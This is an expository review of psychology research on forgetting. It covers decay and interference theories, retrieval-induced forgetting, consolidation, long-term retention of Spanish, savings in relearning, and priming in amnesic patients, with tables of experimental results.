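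If traces decayed at the same rate during sleep and waking, the students should have forgotten the same amount in both. Jenkins and Dallenbach concluded that new impressions cause most forgetting, by interfering with old ones or obliterating them. Their wording left open whether the old impressions were still in storage.

John McGeoch relied on this experiment in his 1932 attack on the law of disuse. He also objected on logical grounds that time cannot cause anything. Iron rusts as time passes, but a chemical reaction makes it rust. This argument defeats a theory in which time itself causes forgetting, but not one in which some slow process in the brain does. Wixted notes that McGeoch doubted such a process existed but could not rule it out.

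McGeoch's own theory had two parts, both about access. According to *Interference and Forgetting*, he thought a cue becomes linked to several responses over a person's life, and retrieving one of them blocks the others. He also thought people may fail to recall something because the right cue is missing, even if they have learned nothing that competes with it.

The sleep experiment is weaker evidence against decay than McGeoch supposed. Altmann and Schunn (2002), in *Integrating Decay and Interference*, point out that it counts against decay only if traces decay as fast during sleep as during waking, and nobody knew whether they do. The students in the two conditions also learned at different times of day, which could have affected how well they learned.

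Sleep also improves recall in people other than the two unusual students, though perhaps by less. In *Data from “A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep on DRM”*, which covers more than 200 people, those who slept recalled an average of 17.33 studied words, and those who stayed awake recalled 13.41.

To examine where such a difference comes from, Fenn and Hambrick (2012) taught people a list of word pairs and counted separately the pairs they gained (missed at first but recalled later) and lost over the next 12 hours. People who slept gained more pairs and lost fewer than people who stayed awake. The gained pairs must already have been in storage when people missed them, so sleep seems to help access to some extent. But sleep had a larger effect on the losses, which could reflect either storage or access.

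### Earlier lists

In 1957 Benton Underwood tried to explain why laboratories disagreed so much about how fast people forget. He examined experiments in which students learned a list until they could recall it perfectly once, then took a test a day later. The materials and the students were similar, but the reported forgetting ranged from 20% of the list to nearly 80%. Underwood found that almost all of this variation depended on how many other lists the students had learned beforehand. Those who had learned many lists forgot far more of the last one.

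This cast doubt on the steep forgetting Ebbinghaus had reported in 1885, because he had tested only himself and had memorised an enormous number of lists. MacLeod writes in *Interference theory* that Underwood thought such reports might have overestimated the normal rate of forgetting by a factor of three.

Proactive interference looks like a failure of access. The students had all recalled the final list perfectly once, so the earlier lists had not kept them from learning it, and the forgetting happened during the delay. Underwood and Leo Postman favoured an explanation that resembles the recovery in Estes's model. In their account, while people learn a new answer to a cue, the old answer at first comes to mind but, because it is wrong, gradually stops doing so. Later it recovers and competes with the new answer.

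Underwood suggested that proactive interference also causes most forgetting outside the laboratory, since people have a lifetime of earlier learning behind them. Wixted describes several results that count against this. In 1960 Underwood and Postman compared three-letter words, such as "age" and "end", with three-letter strings that were not words. People have many more existing associations to words, and these should have recovered and interfered, but people forgot both kinds of list at the same rate over a week. In later experiments by Underwood and Bruce Ekstrand, proactive interference vanished when people spread the earlier learning over four days. Most learning in ordinary life is spread out like this, whereas Underwood's 1957 analysis included only experiments in which people crammed the earlier lists together.

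Sleep posed another problem for Underwood, because it cannot remove what a person learned the day before. He suggested that proactive interference might stop operating during sleep. Ekstrand tested this in 1967 by having people learn two answers to each cue and then sleep or stay awake for eight hours. Sleep improved memory for both sets of answers. If the old answers had been the main obstacle to recalling the new ones, preserving the old ones should have worsened recall of the new. Sleep probably helps by keeping people from learning new things for eight hours.

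### Forgetting within seconds

Decay might be easier to detect over a few seconds, because a person has little time to learn anything else. Peterson and Peterson (1959), in *Short-Term Retention of Individual Verbal Items*, read each of 24 students three consonants and then a three-digit number. The student counted backwards from the number by threes or fours, in time with a metronome, until a light came on, and then tried to recall the consonants. Recall averaged about 67% after 3 or 6 seconds and 11% after 15 or 18 seconds.

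This became the standard evidence that short-term memories decay. The Petersons fitted their data with a curve from Estes's model, in which people forget because learned elements drift out of the active set. They also thought it inaccurate to call what remained a "stimulus trace", and preferred to call it the result of a trial of learning. Berman, Jonides and Lewis nonetheless write in *In Search of Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (2009) that the Petersons attributed the decline to decay.

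In the Petersons' second experiment, some students repeated the letters aloud before they started counting, for one second on some trials and three seconds on others. If repetition only postpones decay, they should then forget equally fast in both cases. They said the letters correctly about 90% of the time during both the short and the long repetition. After 18 seconds of counting, they recalled 34% of the letter groups they had repeated for three seconds and 21% of those they had repeated for one. The Petersons concluded that repetition slows forgetting, much as storage strength does in the Bjorks' theory. But nearly perfect performance at the start could hide a difference in strength. The longer repetition may only have made the letters stronger to begin with, so that they took longer to become unrecallable while weakening just as fast.

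The Petersons also checked whether earlier trials interfered with later ones by comparing successive blocks of 12 trials. Students did slightly better as the session went on. Geoffrey Keppel and Underwood replied in 1962 that blocks of 12 were too long to reveal the interference. They examined only the first three trials and found almost no forgetting on the first. Loftus and Patterson (1975), in *Components of Short-Term Proactive Interference*, report that in one of these experiments recall settled at 99% on the first trial but at 58% by the third. If interference builds up this quickly, much of it would already have been present in the Petersons' first block, especially since their students had two practice trials.

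A score of 99% does not rule out decay, because a trace can weaken a good deal and still be strong enough to recall. *Short Term Forgetting in the Absence of Proactive Interference* reports two experiments in which each person took only one test, so no earlier trials could interfere. People still forgot, though less than they do over many trials. The paper proposes that one component of memory decays within six seconds while another is more stable. Counting backwards may still have contributed to the forgetting, since a person has to remember each number to subtract from it.

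Berman and colleagues avoided both counting and rehearsal by measuring memory for words that people no longer had reason to remember. On each trial, a person saw four words and then said whether another word was one of them. Sometimes that word came from the previous trial. People typically take 50 to 100 milliseconds longer to reject such a word than a new one, because it still seems familiar. If memory for the word decays, this delay should shrink as the gap between trials grows. The researchers varied the gap from 1 to 13 seconds, and in other experiments they had people do other tasks during it. They concluded that decay has a very small effect and interference a much larger one.

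Altmann and Schunn argue that decay and interference work together. A driver who passes a series of speed-limit signs has to remember the latest one. If her memories of the earlier limits never faded, each new sign would add another competing memory, and she would soon be unable to recall the current limit.

Altmann and Schunn reanalysed a 1965 experiment by Nancy Waugh and Donald Norman, which many textbooks cite against decay. People heard a list of digits, at one or four per second, and then had to say which digit had followed a particular one. Recall depended much more on the number of later digits than on the number of seconds, so Waugh and Norman rejected decay. But Altmann and Schunn found a reliable interaction between the two. People recalled early digits better from fast lists and late digits better from slow ones. In their explanation, an early digit in a slow list has had more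 time to decay, and a late digit benefits because its competitors have decayed too. However, the data came from only four people, and the slow lists also gave them more time to take in each digit, which could explain why they recalled late ones better.

Altmann and Schunn also want to count Estes's drifting elements as decay, because they consider any forgetting that depends on time and not on interference to be decay. That might be convenient for predicting recall scores, but it would treat a failure of access as a loss of storage, because the elements that drift away remain learned.

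### Whether interference erases or blocks

John Bergström published the first experiments on interference in memory in 1893 and 1894. He had people sort 80 cards into piles and then sort them again with the piles in new places. The second sort took longer, and people often reached for the old places. He concluded that the old associations persisted and interfered with the new ones.

Arthur Melton and Jean Irwin argued in 1940 that blocking could not be the whole explanation. They had people learn a list, gave them more or less practice on a second list, and then tested them on the first. More practice on the second list made people forget more of the first, as blocking would predict. Blocking also seemed to predict that people would give more answers from the wrong list, but these intrusions became rarer with enough practice. Melton and Irwin therefore proposed a further process, unlearning,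 in which answers from the first list come to mind during practice on the second, go unrewarded because they are wrong, and become less strongly linked to the cue.

Another explanation for the decline in intrusions is that people who have practised the second list thoroughly can tell its answers apart from those of the first. An answer from the second list may still come to mind and block the right one, but they recognise it as wrong and do not say it.

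In 1959 Jean Barnes and Underwood tried to remove this ambiguity by asking for both answers to every cue. The more people practiced the second list, the fewer answers they could give from the first. Many psychologists regarded this decline as strong evidence of unlearning, although Mensink and Raaijmakers later showed that competition during the search could produce the same result. Barnes and Underwood compared the decline to the extinction of a habit, which reduces the tendency to give a response without destroying the response.

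Other evidence suggests that the first list survives. In 1914 Rosa Heine found a good deal of retroactive interference when she tested recall and none when she tested recognition. Later experimenters found some in recognition too. In 1948 Underwood taught people two lists in quick succession and tested them five hours or two days later. At five hours they recalled the second list better. At two days they recalled both equally well, having forgotten some of the second list but none of the first. If learning the second list had erased part of the first and left the rest to decay, recall of the first should have continued to decline.

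In 1971, Endel Tulving and Joseph Psotka applied the method of Tulving and Pearlstone to the problem. People learned between one and six lists, each with 24 words in six categories. Soon after learning a list, they could recall about 70% of its words. At the end, they tried to recall the words from all the lists. The more lists had followed a list, the fewer of its words they recalled, which is ordinary retroactive interference. After receiving the category names, they again recalled about 70% of each list, almost regardless of how many lists had followed it.

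Most of the words that later learning had kept people from recalling were therefore still stored. As in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, people had mainly lost access to whole categories, and they recalled about as many words as before from each category they remembered. Some correct answers may have been guesses, but guessing alone is unlikely to have restored recall so fully.

The experiment shows that a large amount of retroactive interference can occur without any loss of storage. It does not directly refute Melton and Irwin, because its lists used different categories. "Weapons" had a single set of answers, so nobody had to give up an old answer to that cue to learn a new one. The experiment therefore did not test whether two answers to the *same* cue can damage each other. It also took place within one session, so it cannot show what happens to the words over months.

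Experiments on the Petersons' task led to a similar conclusion about proactive interference. When people study similar items on every trial, their recall gets worse, but it improves abruptly if the next items are of a different kind. John Gardiner, Fergus Craik and a colleague showed in 1972 that this improvement can arise at the test. Their participants studied the names of three games on each of four trials. The games were outdoor ones on the first three trials and indoor ones on the fourth, but people did not notice the change unless they were told. Telling them after they had studied the last three names improved recall as much as telling them beforehand. Those names were already in storage by then, so the hint can only have helped people find them.

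Bäuml (1996) notes that while early theories of retroactive interference emphasised lost storage, modern ones mostly explain it as a failure of retrieval.

### Forgetting caused by remembering

Retrieval can also cause interference. *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) introduced the procedure that most researchers now use to study this. In the first experiment, 36 students studied 48 words, six from each of eight categories. Each word was paired with the name of its category, as in "fruit: orange", and the students had five seconds to study each pair.

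They then practised retrieving half the words from half the categories. For each of these words, they saw the category and the word's first two letters, such as "fruit: or", and had to complete the word. They practised each word three times, at growing intervals. After 20 minutes of unrelated reasoning problems, they received the name of each category and had 30 seconds to write down every word they remembered from it.

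This procedure produces three kinds of word. Words from the untouched categories serve as the baseline, since nobody practised anything that competed with them.

| Members of the category | Practised words | Unpractised words from practised categories | Words from unpractised categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common examples | 81.0% | 40.3% | 56.0% |
| Uncommon examples | 66.2% | 34.7% | 41.0% |
| All | 73.6% | 37.5% | 48.4% |

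Practising "orange" made students more likely to recall it, as expected. It also made them less likely to recall "banana" than if they had not practised any fruit at all. The time between study and test was the same in both cases, and the only difference was that the students had retrieved other fruit words, so decay cannot explain the result. The researchers call this effect retrieval-induced forgetting.

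Psychologists disagree about how practicing "orange" makes "banana" harder to recall. On the blocking account, practice strengthens "orange", so it keeps coming to mind in place of "banana" when the student later sees "fruit". On the inhibition account, "banana" becomes harder to recall during the practice itself. The cue "Fruit: or" also brings "banana" to mind, the student has to suppress "banana" to reach "orange", and the suppression persists.

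Uncommon examples help to separate blocking from inhibition. Suppose each of six common fruits has a link of strength 1 to "fruit", and practice adds 2 to three of them. The total rises from 6 to 12, so a search becomes half as likely to find any particular unpractised fruit. If the links to uncommon fruits start at 0.5 and gain as much from practice, the total rises from 3 to 9, and the chance falls by two thirds. Blocking should therefore impair recall of uncommon examples more. If practice instead strengthens the practised links by the same proportion in both groups, recall should fall by the same proportion. But the students' recall of unpractised words fell by 28% of the baseline for common examples and by only 15% for uncommon ones. Inhibition can explain this, because a common fruit is more likely to come to mind during practice and need suppressing.

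The students had also completed fewer of the uncommon words during practice (74%, compared with 90%), so those words may have become weaker competitors. Anderson and colleagues addressed this in a later experiment, where practice caused little forgetting of uncommon words even when the practised words were strong. In another, they controlled the order of the final test so that students could not block the unpractised words by writing the practised ones first, and some forgetting remained.

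An older experiment by Frank DaPolito raises a further problem for blocking, because strengthening one answer to a cue did not make a second answer harder to recall. When people saw the first answer three times instead of once, their recall of it rose from 49% to 82%, but their recall of the second answer hardly changed, from 30% to 32%.

In 1995, Michael Anderson and Barbara Spellman tried to avoid blocking by changing the cue. People who had practised retrieving "blood" from "red" later had more trouble recalling "strawberry" from "food", although they had never studied strawberries as something red. "Blood" should not block anything when the cue is "food". But people might silently think of red things while searching for foods. Other laboratories have also not always found the effect with a new cue.

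The decay and interference accounts disagree about how people lose access to a word such as "banana", but neither requires the word to leave storage. The students still recalled more than a third of the unpractised words, and how quickly people relearn such words provides separate evidence.

### New learning and unfinished memories

Wixted thinks that experiments with competing lists have misled psychologists about everyday forgetting. People rarely have to memorise new answers to the previous day's cues, yet they still forget much of what they learned that day. On his account, new memories take time to consolidate, which makes them harder to disrupt. Mental activity soon after learning interferes with consolidation, even when it is unrelated to the material, because both draw on the same limited resources. A memory disrupted in this way may never have become lasting.

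The idea goes back to Müller and Alfons Pilzecker, who published their experiments in 1900. In one, people studied six pairs of syllables, then a second list either 17 seconds or 6 minutes later. When tested an hour and a half after the first list, they recalled it less well only if the second list had followed after 17 seconds. Müller and Pilzecker concluded that a process in the brain continues after learning and fixes the memory in place.

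Two experiments in the 1920s gave seemingly conflicting results on whether it matters when an interruption comes during the delay. Edward Robinson had people learn three-digit numbers and then a second set at different points in a 20-minute delay. The timing of the second set made no difference. Wixted points out that Robinson's participants read newspaper articles for the rest of the delay, so they were mentally active throughout. Ernest Skaggs tried to keep the delay quiet and used algebra problems as the interruption. Algebra early in the delay usually harmed memory more than algebra later on, though not for everyone. Skaggs's result is hard to check because he relied on trained participants and on their own reports that their minds had been at rest.

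Wixted also cites evidence from brain injuries. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas often removes recent memories while sparing older ones, as one would expect if the older ones had finished consolidating. Alcohol and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories but improve memory for a list learned shortly before. This fits Wixted's account well, since a drug that prevents new learning would also prevent it from disturbing earlier memories.

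Wixted also argues that forgetting slows over time, as it should if the surviving memories are becoming more resistant. This part of the argument is weak, because forgetting also slows when some memories are fragile and others durable, as happens with flashcards.

In 1977 the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren reviewed later experiments and found that nearly all of them showed interference to be no worse when it comes soon after learning. Wixted replies that these experiments used competing answers to the same cues and lasted for days, during which nobody could control what else the participants were doing. The objection is fair, but it leaves his theory with little support from experiments with long delays in people without drugs or brain damage.

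Disrupted consolidation would be a loss of storage, but Müller and Pilzecker's experiment does not establish that storage was lost. They gave people one kind of cue and did not try a better one when it failed. Two lists studied 17 seconds apart are also harder to tell apart at the test than two lists studied 6 minutes apart, so people may have been confusing them. A test like Tulving and Psotka's would help. If strong cues brought back the syllables that people could not recall after an early interruption, consolidation would have been more complete than it seemed.

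### The return of decay

Oliver Hardt, Karim Nader and Lynn Nadel revived decay as an explanation of forgetting in *Decay happens* (2013). They propose that the brain removes memories through a regulated process that operates mostly during sleep. Because the hippocampus stores similar experiences as distinct patterns of activity, which should seldom interfere with one another, they argue that decay is the likelier cause when people lose these memories. On this account, the forgotten information is lost from storage. The proposal answers McGeoch's objection by naming a biological process, though most of the evidence for that process comes from animals.

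The proposal that decay happens mostly during sleep seems to conflict with Jenkins and Dallenbach's finding that people forget less after sleeping than after staying awake. The theory can accommodate this finding if sleep removes only some memories and protects others, or if the interference that sleep prevents outweighs the decay. But then the amount people recall after sleeping cannot by itself support the theory or count against it.

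In *Forgetting Patterns Differentiate Between Two Forms of Memory Representation* (2016), Talya Sadeh and colleagues tested whether decay and interference affect two kinds of memory differently. In recollection, a person remembers the occasion of seeing a word, while in familiarity the word merely seems known. They predicted that recollection would resist interference but decay with time, because it depends on the hippocampus. They expected familiarity to suffer more from interference, because it depends on other areas that keep similar items less separate. They varied the delay and how much the task after learning interfered, and asked people whether they remembered each word or just knew it. The results supported both predictions.

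If they are right, the old debate had no single answer because experimenters were measuring different mixtures of the two kinds of memory. But the evidence for decay is still indirect. People's reports of remembering depend on how they interpret their own experience, and forgetting that increases with the delay could also come from changing cues. Recollecting an occasion may depend especially on its context, which changes most as time passes.

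### Spanish after fifty years

Laboratory delays are short compared with a lifetime. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick published a survey of 733 people who had studied Spanish at school or college, some recently and others up to 50 years before. He tested their vocabulary, grammar and reading comprehension, and asked about their courses, their grades and how often they had used Spanish since. Most had hardly used it.

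Knowledge of Spanish declined for the first three to six years after the last course, then stayed much the same for as long as 30 years before declining again. People who had taken more courses and received better grades knew more at every age. Bahrick described the surviving knowledge as being in "permastore".

Three decades without a noticeable decline are hard to explain if every memory trace decays steadily. They are just as hard to explain if interference builds up with everything a person learns, since these people presumably learned a great deal over that time. The plateau fits the idea that memories become more resistant to forgetting as they age. It would also appear if some Spanish words were durable from the start and the fragile ones were forgotten within a few years.

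Bahrick compared different people who had finished their Spanish courses at different times, instead of following the same people for 50 years, and adjusted statistically for how much they had originally learned. Students in the 1930s may have had different teachers and textbooks from students in the 1970s, and an old grade is only a rough measure of what a student knew. People who remembered some Spanish may also have been more willing to take part. Ageing could have caused the final decline, and it can make retrieval harder as well as damage storage.

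Bahrick's survey is weaker evidence of loss than of retention. A word that someone knows after 40 years with almost no practice must have stayed in storage, but a word she misses may have been lost in the first few years or may still be there and need a better cue. Participants did better when they could choose an answer than when they had to produce one, so at least some of what they could not recall had left a trace. The tests did not measure how quickly participants could relearn the words they had missed.

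## Relearning what can no longer be recalled

Suppose two people who studied Spanish decades ago both fail to recall the word for "bridge". One has lost every trace of it, while the other still has a trace but cannot reach it. If they study the word once more and take another test, the second person should do better because she has less to learn. Relearning can therefore detect memories that a recall test misses.

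Ebbinghaus measured this advantage in 1885 with a savings score, which is the reduction in effort as a percentage of the original effort. If a woman needs 20 readings to learn a list and 12 to relearn it a month later, she has saved 8 readings out of 20, or 40%.

Savings on a whole list do not show that the forgotten items are still in storage. The learner may still remember a third of the list and have only the rest to learn, or may have become better at memorising lists in general. Savings are also hard to compare with other measures. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, quote Crowder's question of how a 50% saving compares with recalling six items out of ten.

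### Old pairs and new pairs

In 1971 T. O. Nelson introduced a method that avoids these problems. People learn pairs such as 17–DOCTOR, then return later and try to recall each noun from its number. Next, they restudy about half of the pairs they missed, along with new pairs made by shuffling the numbers and nouns of the rest. For example, someone who missed 44–BOOK and 96–CHAIR might now study 44–CHAIR and 96–BOOK.

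The new pairs are an essential control. Their numbers and nouns come from the first session, so they should be as familiar as the old pairs, and any general improvement in memorising helps with both. Only the link between number and noun is new. If people learn the old pairs better than the new ones, some trace of the old links has probably survived.

In 1978 Nelson found savings even for pairs that people had neither recalled nor recognised. This was surprising because earlier studies had suggested that recognition was the more sensitive measure. But Groninger and Groninger suspected that his procedure favoured relearning. His participants had learned the pairs for a recall test, and he also measured relearning by recall, so only the recognition test was unfamiliar.

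Groninger and Groninger reversed this bias by having 35 students learn 20 number-noun pairs for a recognition test. They studied the pairs until they had correctly picked each noun once from a set of five. Two to four weeks later, they tried twice to recall the nouns, then tried to match all 20 numbers with all 20 nouns. They failed to recall more than 80% of the pairs. They then studied a mixture of old and new pairs for five seconds each, read numbers for 20 seconds, and took three more tests. The table shows how many pairs they got right.

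| Result before relearning | Pairs studied | Recall within 8 seconds | Recall without a time limit | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither recalled nor recognised | Old | 38.3% | 38.3% | 46.0% |
| Neither recalled nor recognised | New | 25.3% | 31.3% | 33.7% |
| Recognised but not recalled | Old | 60.0% | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| Recognised but not recalled | New | 27.3% | 40.9% | 43.2% |

Students did better with the old pairs on every test, including pairs they had failed to recognise. The comparison may understate the savings, because the old pairs were ones the student had forgotten and so probably included some unusually difficult combinations. The new combinations had not been selected in this way.

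Another possible bias works in the opposite direction, because a weak remaining link between 44 and BOOK may interfere when a student tries to learn 44–CHAIR. Some of the difference could then come from slower learning of new pairs instead of faster relearning of old ones. But a link that no longer exists cannot interfere, so this explanation also requires that something stayed in storage.

The students' failure to recognise a pair is less conclusive than it sounds, because matching 20 numbers with 20 nouns is hard. A student who could not match 96 with CHAIR might have recognised the pair if shown it alone. Groninger and Groninger avoided showing the correct pairs because the students could have learned them by seeing them.

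### How much a saving can show

Groninger and Groninger suggest that a memory can be too weak for recall or recognition but strong enough to benefit from further study. If studying a pair again adds some strength, pairs that start close to the threshold for recall should be more likely to cross it. This fits the finding that savings were larger for pairs that students had recognised.

A single kind of strength can explain savings, the faster relearning of forgotten items. Two pairs that a student cannot recall may both be below the threshold for recall, but one may be much closer to it than the other. Savings therefore support the idea that forgotten items can still be in storage, but they do not show that storage strength and retrieval strength are separate.

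A student may also relearn a pair faster by remembering how she memorised it. Groninger and Groninger give the example of linking 49 with MONEY through the gold rush of 1849. After a few weeks, "49" may no longer bring the gold rush to mind, but seeing it beside MONEY may. The student might instead come up with the same link again without remembering it. But she could invent links for the new pairs too, so this would not by itself give the old pairs an advantage.

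Savings may also come from leftover parts of a memory. A student who remembers only that 17 went with some kind of person will relearn DOCTOR more easily, even if much of the original memory is gone. A damaged memory and an intact but inaccessible one can therefore produce the same saving.

We cannot tell from the size of the saving how many pairs were still in storage. On the recall test with a time limit, students recalled 38% of the unrecognised old pairs and 25% of the matching new ones. About 17% of the old pairs may have been fully intact and come back after one study trial, while students had to learn the rest from scratch. Alternatively, every old pair may have left a faint trace that raised its chance of recall from 25% to 38%.

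Groninger and Groninger found no meaningful difference in savings between delays of two, three and four weeks. The Bjorks would expect this if storage strength never falls. But each delay group had only 11 to 13 students, and two extra weeks is too short a time to reveal a loss that takes years.

### Restudying words that had become harder to recall

Testing whether the two strengths are separate requires items that people have learned equally well but can't recall equally easily. Storm and colleagues used retrieval-induced forgetting to create such items in 2008. If retrieving some words lowers only the retrieval strength of related ones, the new theory of disuse predicts that the impaired words will benefit more from restudy than unimpaired words, and might even become easier to recall. If each word had only one strength, and restudy added the same amount to all of them, the impaired words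 would remain harder to recall.

In the experiment, 240 students at the University of California, Los Angeles studied 48 words, six common examples from each of eight categories, at one word per second. In a block of retrieval practice, they tried to think of examples from four of the categories that had not been on the list, using the category name and two letters as cues. In a block of relearning, they saw all the words from four categories again for one second each. Two of these categories had received retrieval practice and two had not.

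Each student was in one of five groups. The first group had one block of retrieval practice, and the second had one block of retrieval practice followed by one of relearning. The other groups kept alternating between the two, for a total of three, four or five blocks. After a five-minute task, all the students saw each category name with the first letter of a studied word and had three seconds to say the word.

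Students found a suitable answer to only 31% to 37% of the cues during practice, but the attempts still impaired recall of the studied words. Among words they did not restudy, recall from the practised categories was 29% after one block of practice, 26% after two and 22% after three, while recall from the other categories stayed at 30% or 31%.

The researchers measured the effect of relearning by comparing the two groups whose last block was relearning with two groups that had stopped one block earlier.

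| Words | Last block was practice | Last block was relearning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From practised categories | 31% | 45% | 14 points |
| From other categories | 36% | 42% | 6 points |

The impaired words gained significantly more, as the theory predicts. They also overtook the others, but their final lead of three percentage points fell just short of significance (p = .07). The lead was five points after two rounds of relearning and two points after one, but this difference was not significant either.

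The impaired words improved more than their lower starting recall can explain. Relearning eliminated about 9% of the misses for the unimpaired words. The same proportional improvement would have raised recall of the impaired words to only about 37%, but students recalled 45%.

According to the theory, the impaired words should gain more storage strength from restudy than the others, which then slows their loss of retrieval strength. Any advantage should therefore grow with time, so the impaired words need not overtake the others within five minutes. Storm and colleagues predict this pattern for longer delays but did not test it in this experiment.

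They also argue that the results count against a permanent loss from storage, because such a loss should have left the impaired words harder to recall even after relearning. The results are good evidence against substantial damage to the stored words, but a small loss could have gone unnoticed if seeing the words again repaired it. The relearning phase also included no new words, so the experiment compares impaired words only with unimpaired ones and does not show how much faster people relearned either kind than they would have learned something new.

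### Attempts to repeat the result

S. P. Callahan repeated the 2008 experiment for the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a large effort to check published findings. According to the project's data on R-universe, Callahan tested 270 people and had a 96% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The impaired words did not gain more from relearning than the others (p = .94). Callahan rated the procedure as virtually identical to the original, although the participants had different language backgrounds.

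This result is a serious problem for the claim that impaired words gain more. If retrieval practice made words harder to recall in Callahan's experiment, relearning did not reduce the difference. But if it did not make them harder to recall, the theory predicts no extra gain, and the experiment did not test the theory.

Other experiments found that restudy does remove retrieval-induced forgetting. In *The costs and benefits of testing text materials*, Little, Storm and Bjork (2011) found this with passages of text instead of word lists. In *On the durability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) tested whether the forgetting and the benefit of restudy last a week. Their 64 students completed five blocks of retrieval practice and, between blocks, restudied the words from half of the categories. They took a test on half of the words after five minutes and on the other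 half a week later.

Without restudy, retrieval practice lowered recall of related words by 15.3 percentage points after five minutes and 8.9 points after a week. With restudy, recall of the impaired words was 2.4 points higher than recall of the others after five minutes and 0.5 points lower after a week, and neither difference was significant. The experiment was poorly suited to showing that restudy can make impaired words easier to recall than the others, because it ended with retrieval practice, which could impair them again.

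The same paper reports that impaired words can also recover without restudy. The researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that tested people on the same words after five minutes and again after a week. People recalled 6.5% of the impaired words on the second test after missing them on the first, compared with 3.3% of the unimpaired words. The recovered words must have been in storage throughout. But people had missed more of the impaired words on the first test, so more of them could come back, and the difference may not reflect a special kind of recovery.

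Later work had suggested that restudy might not remove the forgetting, so Storm and Soares (2021) tested this again in two experiments, reported in *Relearning can eliminate the effect of retrieval-induced forgetting*. Restudy again removed the forgetting, even after three rounds of retrieval practice. They concluded that, at least under the conditions they used, the practice had made the words temporarily less accessible.

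Benjamin Storm was an author of all the successful experiments, so a further replication by an independent laboratory would be valuable. These experiments reasonably support the idea that impaired words can catch up after restudy. The evidence that they overtake words that were never impaired is much weaker, because their lead was not significant in either the 2008 or the 2012 experiment.

### Reversing the spacing effect

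Robert Bjork had been interested in the benefits of forgetting long before these experiments. Bjork (2016) recalls a mathematical model in which people could learn an item from another presentation only after forgetting it from short-term memory. Lee Cuddy and Larry Jacoby reported a related result in 1982. They gave people a task between two presentations of the same material. When the task was more similar to the material, people forgot more of the first presentation but had better recall after the second.

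The same idea led Nate Kornell, Robert Bjork and a colleague named Cheung to the reversed spacing effect: rereading passages about regions of the world immediately helped more than rereading them after a delay. The Bjork Lab suggests it may be a law of memory that people learn more when information is less accessible, and that the benefit of spacing is only a common consequence of that law.

The result is hard to assess because the lab doesn't report recall scores or the number of participants. It cites the work only as a 2009 study, with Kornell as first author in one place and Bjork in another, and names no journal. The experiment does not seem to have been published as a journal article.

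People who reread a passage immediately may also have found it easier to compare the regions, because the competing passages were still fresh in their minds. They could have noticed which facts belonged to which region and confused them less on the final test. The lab reports that seeing examples of different categories close together helps people learn to tell them apart. Comparison could therefore produce the reversed spacing effect even if low access did not help. Bjork and Allen's 1970 experiment is better evidence on whether low access helps, because repeating numbers made the words harder to recall without giving people anything useful to compare them with.

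## Implicit memory after explicit recall is lost

Relearning experiments present the forgotten material again, so their results always include some new learning. An implicit test can detect a memory trace without reteaching the material. If a person does better on the test with items she encountered earlier than with comparable new ones, psychologists call the difference priming.

Two common tests use incomplete words. In word-fragment completion, a person tries to fill in the missing letters of a word, such as A--A--IN. Only ASSASSIN fits. In word-stem completion, she sees the first few letters of a word, such as CHA, and writes the first word that comes to mind. Many words fit, but people who have recently read CHAIR write it more often than people who have not.

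Someone who fails to recall CHAIR in such an experiment still knows the word but has forgotten that it was on the list. Priming shows that reading the list changed something, but the change could be either a memory of the list that they cannot reach or a small increase in how easily they read and produce the word.

### The same letters with different instructions

People with amnesia after brain damage may speak and reason normally but forget a list of words within minutes. Warrington and Weiskrantz (1968), in *New Method of Testing Long-term Retention with Special Reference to Amnesic Patients*, showed such patients drawings and words with most of the lines missing, then more and more complete versions until the patients could name them. When the patients repeated the task, they could name less complete versions than before. According to Schacter et al. (1993), patients in such studies apparently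 did not remember having done the task.

In *Amnesic syndrome* (1970), Warrington and Weiskrantz tested amnesic patients' memory for words in several ways. The patients did much worse than a control group at recall and recognition, but about as well at identifying fragmented words and completing words from their first letters. Warrington and Weiskrantz took this as evidence that amnesia is a problem of retrieval. They thought the patients had stored the words, and that the letters helped them find the right ones by ruling out the others.

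In 1984, Peter Graf, Larry Squire and George Mandler gave amnesic patients and controls a list of words to study, then tested them with word stems under two different instructions. When asked to write the first word that came to mind, the patients produced as many words from the list as the controls did. When asked to use the stems to help them remember the list, the patients did worse. These results cast doubt on the view that the stems simply made the stored words easier to reach, since the patients should then have matched the controls under both instructions.

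Amnesic patients have since shown normal priming in many experiments, as *Preserved Priming of Novel Objects in Patients with Memory Disorders* (1991) notes. Many of these used familiar words, so priming might only make existing knowledge easier to use for a while. Postle and Corkin tested this in *Impaired word-stem completion priming but intact perceptual identification priming with novel words* (1998). They studied H.M., who had been amnesic since a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953, using words that had entered common use only after his operation. H.M. showed normal priming when he had to identify these words under poor viewing conditions, but not when he had to complete them from their first few letters.

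Stem completion may therefore require the person to know the word already. But existing knowledge cannot explain all priming, because H.M. did benefit from seeing the new words, and other amnesic patients showed priming for drawings of objects they had never seen before the experiment.

### Priming after a week

Healthy people can also show priming for words they do not recognise. In *Priming Effects in Word-Fragment Completion Are Independent of Recognition Memory* (1982), Tulving, Schacter and Stark had 24 people study 96 uncommon words for five seconds each. They tested half of the words an hour later and the other half after a week, mixing in an equal number of new words each time. The table shows the results for words that had not yet appeared in another test.

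| Response | After 1 hour | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a studied word | 78% | 58% |
| Wrongly "recognised" a new word | 23% | 33% |
| Completed the fragment of a studied word | 47% | 46% |
| Completed the fragment of a new word | 30% | 32% |

The gap between studied and new words fell from 56 to 24 percentage points in recognition, but only from 17 to 14 points in fragment completion. The 3-point drop was no larger than the ordinary variation in the data.

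The fragment test was not purely implicit. The researchers told people that some of the words came from the list, so some people may have deliberately searched their memory of it for words that fitted. However, this strategy should have worked less well after a week, when their recognition was much worse. Priming may also have fallen in the first hour, when nobody was tested.

Tulving and colleagues also examined whether people completed more fragments of the words they recognised. When the recognition test came first, there was little difference. After an hour, people completed 65% of the studied words they had called old and 63% of those they had called new. But they had just read every word in full on the recognition test, which alone raised completion of unstudied words from about 31% to 54%. Much of the priming therefore came from that test, which would have helped with recognised and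 unrecognised words alike.

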